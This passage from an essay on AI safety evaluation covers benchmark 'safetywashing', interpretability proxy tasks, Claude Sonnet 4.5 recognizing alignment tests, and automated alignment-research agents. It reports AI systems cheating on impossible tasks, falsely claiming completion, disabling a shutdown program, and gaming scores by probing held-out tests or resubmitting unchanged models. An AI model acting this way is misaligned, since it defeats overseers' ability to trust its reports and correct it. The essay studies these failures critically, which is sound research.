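Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the orders are identical and −100% if they are reversed. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

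| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
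| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behavior in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training. Verbal arguments were a poor guide to which ones would. For example, scores on ANLI, an older set of questions written to fool language models, had a correlation of 81.5% with ability, although one could argue that resisting hostile inputs is a separate skill from intelligence. That argument does seem to hold for jailbreaks.

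A metric's formula can matter as much as what it is meant to measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 60% and is right 60% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. The scores differ because the Brier score combines a calibration term with an accuracy term. Across chat models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that keeps only the calibration term.

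Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing training methods on the same starting model, so that a difference in size can't explain a better TruthfulQA score. Ren and colleagues accept this objection in principle but doubt that people will keep to the rule once a benchmark is popular. BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, has a version with clear answers that was intended only as a comparison for the ambiguous version. Google DeepMind reported results on the clear version as a measure of safety, even though they had a 76.8% correlation with ability.

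The classification of some benchmarks is also open to dispute. GPQA's questions were meant partly for experiments on scalable oversight, in which people try to judge answers they could not have produced. The main result of these experiments is how often the judge is right, which GPQA scores alone don't measure. The 26 models also ranged from very weak to fairly strong, and a wide range tends to raise correlations. Among a few leading models of similar ability, the same benchmarks might separate safer models from less safe ones much better. Randomly assigned scores would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out.

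I find their practical conclusion more useful than the count. If a property improves whenever models get larger, safety researchers should probably work on something else, because ordinary development will take care of it. They should look for failures that persist or get worse. Evidence from 2026 suggests that dishonesty about difficult work is one of these. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Both models are far more capable than any in the 2024 study.

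### Sparse autoencoders and the search for a better proxy

A score can also mislead the people who build research tools. A language model represents text as lists of thousands of numbers. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so inspecting the numbers one at a time reveals little. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to reconstruct such a list by adding together a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers hope that each pattern will correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or an error in a program.

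The usual score measures how closely the rebuilt list matches the original when the autoencoder may use a set number of patterns. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that improved this score. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team judged that it had made significant tactical errors. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one, and the team could not say how useful it was to reduce the error.

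The team learned more when it tried to use the patterns. It had predicted that detectors built from them would work better than ordinary detectors on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The patterns also worked poorly for making models forget selected knowledge. They were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows any facts about a person it is reading about. The team concluded that the tool was useful but did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

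As a remedy, the team proposes that researchers pair a "North Star" with a proxy task. The North Star is an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI go well, such as identifying the hidden goals of future systems. The proxy task is one that researchers can attempt with current models and score objectively. For example, one group can train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and another group that doesn't know the goal can try to discover it. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make researchers believe they had come closer to the North Star. Reducing reconstruction error fails this test because the team sees no clear North Star behind it.

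The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one of its experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems when it learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown program. This looked like self-preservation, and the researchers investigated it without any of their specialized tools. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was merely confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied.

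Proxy tasks can drift from the goal too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the North Star, and to replace the proxy when it does. Critics reply that the hard part is noticing the divergence, which the advice doesn't address. It doesn't specify when to check or who should do it, and researchers who have spent months on a task may be the last to see that it has stopped being informative.

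Other critics worry that researchers will pursue useful results at the expense of understanding. If a method explains something about a model but does worse than a simpler method on the proxy task, researchers will tend to abandon it. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same problem with a contractor who neglects careful work when the bonus depends on speed. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can also test understanding, because anyone who understands a behavior should be able to predict what will change it.

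In one project, Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "assistant" character is and explored for a month or two before it had a definite task. Lindsey finds objective tasks valuable as a final check but not especially helpful along the way. The DeepMind team thinks that early access to new models and unusually good judgment make exploring without a task less risky for Lindsey's team than for most. Choosing the task late also keeps researchers from spending months optimizing for it.

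### A model that recognized its tests

DeepMind's main example of useful work on a proxy task also came from Lindsey's team. The work began when an alignment test gave a suspiciously good result. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios with an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the model never took a misaligned action, but in more than 80% of its responses it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

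Anthropic's researchers then partly suppressed internal activity that seemed to accompany this recognition. They tried more than a dozen versions of the experiment. The rate of misaligned actions was between 0 and 5% in most versions and rose to 8–9% in the most effective ones. Random interference of the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the increase probably did not come just from damaging the model. The researchers could not rule out that they had also suppressed something related to ethical behavior.

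Other results in the document are more favorable to the model than the jump from 0% to 8%. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the older model misbehaved more than 40% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 never did. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests raised its rate on the sabotage set to only a few percent. On a third set, about financial crimes, its rate stayed at zero. If the highest figures are right, recognition of tests could explain most of the apparent improvement on the first set but very little of the improvement on the sabotage set. The highest figure may be partly due to luck, since it comes from the best of many attempts, but the true rate could also be higher because the suppression was only partial.

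The model may have produced these results without scheming. Anthropic suggests that noticing a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. The score is still hard to rely on, because most real situations will contain no such reminder. ImageNet doesn't have this problem, since an image model can't recognize that a photograph comes from a benchmark and behave differently as a result.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Sonnet 4.5 for deception, had the same difficulty. It could not rule out that the model's deception rates were low partly because the model recognized the tests (Fortune, 2025). For its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results for three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. Anthropic explained that the model had recognized all three as tests, and that it did not trust the results to represent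 behavior in real situations (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison).

Running more tests helps less if they share this weakness. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If these errors are independent, the chance that the model passes all three is 0.8%. If all three errors occur exactly when the model realizes it is being tested, the chance remains 20%. Bowkis and colleagues regard combining such related evidence as one of the hardest tasks in alignment research. Someone who treats the results as independent can become far too confident that a model is safe, even when every individual result is correct.

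### Nine agents and one score

By 2026 AI agents could do some of the optimizing themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published that April by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described giving agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had introduced. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels, including the mistakes. Researchers want the stronger model to do better than the weak one, which stands in for people who must one day supervise AI more capable than themselves.

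The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75% after learning from the teacher. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.75. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

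Wen and colleagues used two small public models, with about half a billion and four billion parameters. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five more days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 and cost about $18,000. With the invented numbers above, the researchers' student would score 64.6% and the Claude copies' student 79.4%.

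The agents had some advantages in this comparison. They worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect let them practice on the held-out test.

The agents did best when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example received. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas and made less progress, though their PGR was still almost three times the human PGR. Kitcher's chemists all chose crystallography because they all judged it the best method, but a brief suggestion was enough to make the agents try different approaches. The agents did worse when they were given a fixed sequence of steps to follow.

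In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers tried two of the resulting methods on other tasks. They could adjust a method's settings but not change its components. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging math solutions and 0.47 on judging code, still about twice the human result for code. The second reached 0.75 on math but worsened results on code.

Transfer to a production model was weaker still. The researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to extract the information the method needed from the larger model. The method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial did not test the 0.97 method at that scale. The project produced no evidence of a gain on a production model, though one trial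 is too little to rule out success with other methods or settings.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the math task, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so the student could choose that answer and ignore its teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the right answer. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the agents found a new trick after each repair to the system.

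Fresh test questions would not always have exposed the cheating. Some of the shortcuts also worked on the harder math and coding questions that the researchers had prepared to check whether methods generalized, because those questions contained the same patterns. A transfer test can expose a shortcut only if it differs from the original test in the feature the shortcut depends on. In the flood example, the winning forecasts would have looked excellent if tested against a second gauge just below the same dam.

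Even a PGR of 1, achieved without cheating, would not show that a method works for supervising a superhuman AI, because a small model's mistakes may be quite unlike a human supervisor's. The researchers also needed the correct answers to calculate the score. Anthropic hopes that better methods would help train agents to do alignment research that has no such score, but the experiment did not test this.

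### Ten failures and a separate audit

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested transfer more strictly. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in small public models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five copies worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one GPU.

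Instead of a single benchmark, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the fractions using the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by excelling on the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's performance in math, general knowledge or following instructions. Every method started from the same model and could not win by making it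 larger, which addresses the main complaint in "Safetywashing".

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest share for flattery and the highest for exploiting flaws in a goal. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters. The researchers then tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and talks with another to draw out bad behavior. The models trained with the agents' methods did better than the originals in almost every case.

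Petri provides the strongest evidence of transfer in these experiments because Chen and colleagues did not use it to select methods. They used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so good results there could partly reflect that choice. They also found that improvements did not generalize when agents optimized only one benchmark. This may partly explain why these methods transferred better than the April ones, but the two studies used different tasks and models. The larger models used to test transfer were still fairly small, with at most about 14 billion parameters. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, but they worked on those models directly, so these runs did not test transfer from small models to large ones.

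The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method scored higher than the human ideas on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Most agents stayed close to the published literature. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained a model on its own unflattering answers, a technique that people had already described.

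In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score, so the score was no longer an independent check. Anthropic's full training also had to prevent many problems that Petri's score leaves out. Rejecting methods that made the model more likely to recognize tests was a sensible precaution, because they might have produced another misleading zero.

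A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts across the ten failures, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, much as companies could do by entering several versions of a model in Chatbot Arena. The researchers reported no methods from flagged attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a commercial model would normally go through.

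### Which alignment research people can evaluate

Both automated studies used problems with a score, and Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems can't be scored so cleanly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, such as weak-to-strong supervision, they check whether a measurement has improved. In what he calls normal science, they also have to interpret experiments and decide what to try next, but new data or a mathematical check can correct them. They can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it.

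Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, even when no single score measures the results. People have a good record of judging research in physics and biology, and alignment experiments have some advantages over those fields. Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity, change it, and repeat experiments quickly. A bold new idea can also count as experimental research if its predictions are testable, as those of Einstein's theory of relativity were.

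Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, where experts often disagree for decades. His examples include ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, MIRI's theory of logical uncertainty and Google DeepMind's overall approach to safety. He expects that building a safe superintelligence will require more work of this kind. He is cautiously optimistic that, without a major conceptual advance, people can first build AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts.

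He plans to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether those people do better with an AI's help. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to rediscover them with the model's help. Because the experimenters know the right answer in both cases, they can measure whether the help works.

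Bowkis and colleagues doubt that experimental work can be separated so easily from judgment. An agent that tests a model for deception must decide which behaviors to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Someone must then decide what the results imply about a more capable model in circumstances that nobody can safely reproduce. A mistaken judgment in most sciences leads to a failed experiment and another attempt, but in alignment it could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

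When an AI reviewer points out a flaw in an argument, a person can usually check whether the flaw is real, but when it reports that nothing is wrong, there may be no practical way to check. Planting mistakes solves part of this problem. If experimenters plant ten mistakes and the reviewer finds six, they know it missed four of them. That miss rate is a good estimate for real mistakes only if they resemble the ones people think to plant, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make many mistakes that do not.
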